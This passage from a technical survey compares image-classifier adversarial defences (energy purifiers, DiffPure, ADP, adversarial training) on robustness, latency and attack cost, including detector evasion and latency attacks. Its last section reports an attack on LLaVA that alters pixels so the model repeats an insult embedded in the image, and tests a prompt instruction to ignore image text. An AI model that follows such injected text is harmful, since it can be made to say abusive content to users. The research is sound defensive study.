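*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists a Swin-L by Xu and colleagues as the leader on ImageNet. Swin-L is 1.5 times as wide as Swin-B, which has 87.8 million weights, and the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so Swin-L has about 198 million. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested lower-ranked classifiers on 1,000 images at ε = 4/255. A ConvNeXt-S with 50.3 million weights had 75.0% natural and 53.6% robust accuracy, and the Swin-L should be more robust than that. A ConvNeXt-T with 28.6 million weights, about the size of a ResNet-50, had 50.1% robust accuracy.

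Purifiers cannot enter this ranking. The project's description, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench*, says that the ranking accepts only defences with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop, because other defences often make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust.

### The defences side by side

The table gives the lowest credible robust accuracy for each system. "Runs" is the number of chains or purification runs per prediction, and a dash means there is no published time.

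| Defence | Test | Steps | Runs | Reported time | Natural / robust | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10 | 5 | – | 90.9% / 9.9% | AutoAttack, ignoring the sampler |
| Energy purifier, 2020 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1,500 | 150 | 13 s per 100 chains, RTX 2070 Super | 84.1% / 54.9% | BPDA and EOT |
| Energy purifier, smooth version | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1,500 | 50 | – | 84.5% / 6.1% | Exact gradients and EOT |
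| Energy purifier, 2022 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1,500 | 128 | – | 79% / 56.7% | BPDA and EOT |
| ADP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10 | 10 | 176 × classifier | 86.9% / 33.7% | Exact gradients and EOT |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 100 | 10 | 10.6 s per run, V100 | 89.0% / 39.5% | AutoAttack with exact gradients |
| EB-JDAT | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0 | 1 | One pass | 90.4% / 66.3% | AutoAttack |
| RobustBench leader | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0 | 1 | One pass | 93.6% / 75.3% | AutoAttack |
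| Energy purifier, 2022 | ImageNet, 2/255 | 200 | 64 | – | 68.3% / 38% | BPDA and EOT |
| DiffPure | ImageNet, 4/255 | 150 | 10 | 17.1 s per run, V100 | 67.8% / 30–33% | AutoAttack with exact gradients |
| OSCP | ImageNet, 4/255 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 s, "F40" | 77.6% / 74.2% | AutoAttack, probably ignoring the purifier |
| ConvNeXt-S | ImageNet, 4/255 | 0 | 1 | One pass | 75.0% / 53.6% | AutoAttack |

OSCP's 74.2%, the highest ImageNet figure, is not comparable with the others because the attack almost certainly did not take the purifier into account. The figures obtained with BPDA are probably also too high, as they were for the smooth energy purifier. The energy purifier for ImageNet was tested against an attacker who could change each pixel only half as much as in the other ImageNet tests.

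The times are even harder to compare, because the energy purifier's time is for a full batch on a consumer card, DiffPure's is for a single image on a data-centre card, and ADP's is a multiple of the time for a classifier pass. Ranking the defences by seconds would mostly reflect differences in hardware and batch size.

Five CIFAR-10 rows are reasonably comparable, because the attacker had accurate gradients for the whole system. Robust accuracy is 6.1% with 1,500 sampling steps, 39.5% with 100, 33.7% with ten, and 66.3% and 75.3% in the two systems without sampling. Overall, longer delays have not come with more protection, but the systems differ in much more than chain length, so this does not mean that sampling lowers robustness.

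### What a purifier still offers

A purifier can still protect an existing classifier without changing its weights, which adversarial training cannot do.

The 1,500-step purifier lowered its classifier's natural accuracy by 11.2 points, even though that classifier never had to learn from attacked images. Adversarial training lowered natural accuracy by less, an average of 7.6 points when Bunzel compared each CIFAR-10 entry with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. MixedNUTS, a RobustBench entry that combines a robust and an ordinary classifier, reaches 95.2% natural accuracy without any sampling.

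The evidence for protection against attacks not used in training is better. Under small Euclidean changes, DiffPure came within about six points of a classifier trained against those changes. But the smooth energy purifier did much worse, and the low-frequency attack broke DiffPure almost completely.

Adversarial training can also protect against attacks not used in training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* trained networks only against per-pixel perturbations. Small changes to the architecture and training, mainly to the first layers, improved robustness to other kinds of perturbation even more than to the kind used in training. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, found that training against a distribution of attacks could protect against quite different ones.

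Arce and colleagues derived two defences from the same kind of statistical model, one used at prediction and one in training, which makes their computation easy to compare. Their simplest defence at prediction estimates which original image could have produced the received one by comparing the received image with every training image. With 50,000 training images and ten sampled sets of weights, each prediction requires 500,000 comparisons. They turned to the training version because it does this kind of computation once, in advance.

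The RobustBench leader needs 9.6 classifier passes. With the same computation, the purifier ADP could take only about five steps in a single run, while it normally takes ten steps in each of ten runs.

### A budget of 50 milliseconds

Suppose a system has 50 milliseconds to label each image. The 2020 energy purifier took 8.7 milliseconds per step for a batch of 100 chains, so at most five steps fit, even with no time set aside for the classifier. Hill and colleagues found that purifying for up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness against an adaptive attack.

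Dividing 8.7 milliseconds by the 100 chains gives 0.087 milliseconds per chain and step, but this measures throughput, not latency, so it doesn't show that 575 steps would fit in the budget. A single chain on an otherwise idle card might take less than 8.7 milliseconds per step. At one millisecond per step, 50 steps would fit, which is still too few for the defence to have much effect. Fitting in all 1,500 steps would require each to take 0.033 milliseconds, about 260 times as fast as the measured speed.

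DiffPure took about 100 milliseconds per step on a V100, so not even one step fits the latency budget. OSCP's single pass also takes 100 milliseconds. ADP comes closer. If a WRN-28-10 pass takes 5 milliseconds, each ADP step takes about 8.3 milliseconds, and five steps plus the classifier take about 46 milliseconds when the repeated runs are done in parallel. Five steps are half of ADP's usual chain, and the full chain had only 33.7% robust accuracy.

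On the same assumption, the RobustBench leader would fit the budget in either of two cases. It would take about 48 milliseconds if its time grew in proportion to its computation, or closer to 17 milliseconds if the graphics card handled the extra width in parallel and the time depended mainly on depth.

### Purifying only suspicious images

A defender could cut the average cost by purifying only images that a detector flags. If the share flagged is r, the average cost is

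cost of detector and classifier + r × cost of purification

With 150 chains, the 2020 purifier uses 19.5 seconds of GPU time per image. Purifying only the images that the detector flags would cut the average to about one second if it flags 5% of normal images and attacks are rare, but each flagged image would still take as long as before. Natural accuracy would also rise, from 84.1% to about 94.7%, if the flagged images are no harder than the rest. Bringing the average down to 50 milliseconds would require flagging no more than one image in 390.

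An attacker can respond by evading the detector, because unflagged images go straight to the ordinary classifier, which has no robustness. If the attacker can get nine images in ten past the detector and fool the classifier with them, robust accuracy is at most 10%, however good the purifier is. Beadini and Masi's attack on their own energy detector shows that such evasion can be easy.

### Stopping early and running fewer chains

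Another way to save time is to stop a chain when the image seems clean. If 80% of images stopped after 300 steps and the rest ran for 1,500, the average would be 540 steps, 64% fewer than if every image ran for 1,500.

*Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (Malloy, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to set the length of the sampling chain in an energy model that answers questions. A second model, which stores how earlier inputs went, either sets the number of steps in advance or determines after each step whether to continue. The second option gives finer control but takes more computation. The paper treats an input as easy if its energy falls quickly and then settles at a low value.

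Stopping a purifier when the energy settles would be risky. Hill and colleagues found that attacked images had only slightly higher energy than normal ones, so the energy could settle while much of the attack remained. Stopping when the predicted label stops changing would be worse, because almost every attacked image still has the wrong label after ten steps, and purification would end with that label.

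Running fewer chains on clear cases is safer. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the true class's lead over the runner-up has a standard deviation of 2 across chains, so the average over ten chains has a standard deviation of 0.63. The defender runs ten chains, stops if one class leads by more than 1.9 on average, and otherwise runs 140 more. If an image has a true lead of 4, the defender almost always stops after ten chains. If the true lead is 0.5, the defender almost always runs all 150, and the chance of stopping early with the wrong label is below 0.01%.

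If 80% of images are clear and 20% are close, the average image needs about 38 chains, which cuts GPU time from 19.5 seconds to about 5. Hill and colleagues used a similar shortcut when testing their defence. They ran 15 chains at each attack step and checked with 150 only when those 15 gave the wrong label.

However, this method does not shorten the sequence of 1,500 steps. With enough processors to run all 150 chains at once, it would double the wait for close cases, because the extra chains start only after the first ten finish.

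### Inputs chosen to be slow

Each of these savings depends on most inputs being easy, but an attacker can send hard ones. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, call this a latency attack, which is meant to make a system slow or unavailable and may leave its predictions unchanged. They note that attacks on networks with adaptive computation can cancel the savings and sometimes make these networks do more computation than one that always does the full work.

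When a purifier runs only on flagged images, an attacker can overload it with little extra traffic. If the fast path takes 5 milliseconds of GPU time and the slow path takes 19.5 seconds, one flagged image takes as much GPU time as 3,900 unflagged ones. A service that receives 100 normal images per second and flags 5% of them needs about 98 GPUs for purification. An attacker who sends five more images per second, all of which trigger the flag, doubles that number while adding only 5% to the traffic. The attacker doesn't need to optimise these images carefully, since random noise or a picture of an unfamiliar object may have high enough energy to trigger the flag.

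Gu and colleagues recommend a work budget, a limit on how much work can enter a compute-intensive stage. They stress that limiting the stage's output does not help, because the system has already done the work by then. For a purifier, this means limiting how many images it accepts per second, but the defender still has to decide what to do with the excess. Classifying those images without purification would let an attacker fill the queue and then send an adversarial image. Rejecting or delaying them would make the service worse for ordinary users, which may be what the attacker wanted.

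Running fewer chains on clear cases is less vulnerable to attacks that increase computation. An attacker can send images that all need 150 chains, but this only raises the computation to what it would be without the shortcut. Such an attack can't increase the computation of a purifier that always runs the same number of steps and chains.

### Making the attacker pay

A slow defence also slows down anyone who attacks through it. In *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025) design their defence to exploit this. Their purifier learns to push an image slightly past its clean original, in the direction that makes the classifier more certain of the right answer. They combine it with two diffusion processes, one for the received image and one for a copy recoloured to match a training image, so an attacker has to work through both.

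The next table gives the attack time per image and the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, measured on V100 cards.

| Attack | DiffPure | Two-path defence |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA and EOT | 593 s / 80.9% | 6,881 s / 81.3% |
| PGD and EOT | 3,633 s / 46.9% | 22,722 s / 53.1% |

The stronger attack took about an hour per image against DiffPure and 6.3 hours against the two-path defence. The gain in robustness from 46.9% to 53.1% is uncertain because it amounts to four images, from 30 to 34 out of 64. Yeh and colleagues also reported 93.8% accuracy under DiffAttack, but say it follows only one of the two paths. The defence had already fallen to 53.1% under PGD, so the 93.8% reflects a failed attack. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that even their own figures may be too high because their gradients are approximate.

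In another experiment, they computed DiffPure's attack gradient separately for each of its 100 steps, whereas the original test had treated the whole process as one calculation. Computing it this way lowered robust accuracy on 64 CIFAR-10 images from 76.6% to 64.1%.

The attack takes longer mainly because the defence takes longer, so the defender also needs more compute time. The defender needs it for every image, while the attacker needs it only for the images they want to change. Suppose an attack uses 200 steps with 20 noise draws each, and a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. Attacking one image then takes as much compute as 12,000 predictions. If the defender labels a million images a day, each extra second per prediction adds as much compute time for the defender as for someone attacking about 83 images a day. An attacker who needs only one successful image uses far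 less compute than the defender.

The attacker can also take shortcuts that the defender cannot, such as Lee and Kim's five-step substitute for DiffPure. Attacks take less time as graphics cards get faster, even if the defence stays the same. Athalye and colleagues' objection to counting attack time as robustness therefore still applies. Slowing attacks down may still help when the attacker has little time, for instance if he has to alter each frame of a live video as it arrives, but it does not help against a picture prepared in advance.

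### More computation for models that are already robust

Researchers have also tested whether computation at prediction time makes language models more robust. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) starts from results by Zaremba and colleagues, who found that longer reasoning helped models resist many text attacks but helped much less against altered images. As reasoning increased to its maximum, the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's o1-v fell from 46% to 39%.

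McDonald and colleagues suspected that a model has to interpret an attacked image correctly before extra reasoning can help. They compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, each with a different amount of adversarial training. Each image contained an insult written as text, and an attacker altered the pixels by up to 16/255 to make the model repeat it. In half of the tests, the prompt also included an instruction to ignore any text in the image.

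The next table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps. A higher loss means the model was further from repeating the insult.

| Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Medium | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Heavy | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction did not help the untrained model, but it made the heavily trained one much harder to attack. These results average only two runs, and a longer attack might still have succeeded. In another test, McDonald and colleagues made a reasoning model's image encoder more robust. Longer reasoning then considerably improved the model's accuracy on attacked images, but it had helped the original model only a little.

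Purifiers have not followed this pattern. Most of them protect classifiers with no robustness of their own. McDonald and colleagues found extra computation least useful in that setting, but ADP and DiffPure did add some protection there. DiffPure's purifier lowered robustness when placed in front of an adversarially trained classifier. The difference may arise because a purifier changes the image, while longer reasoning does not.
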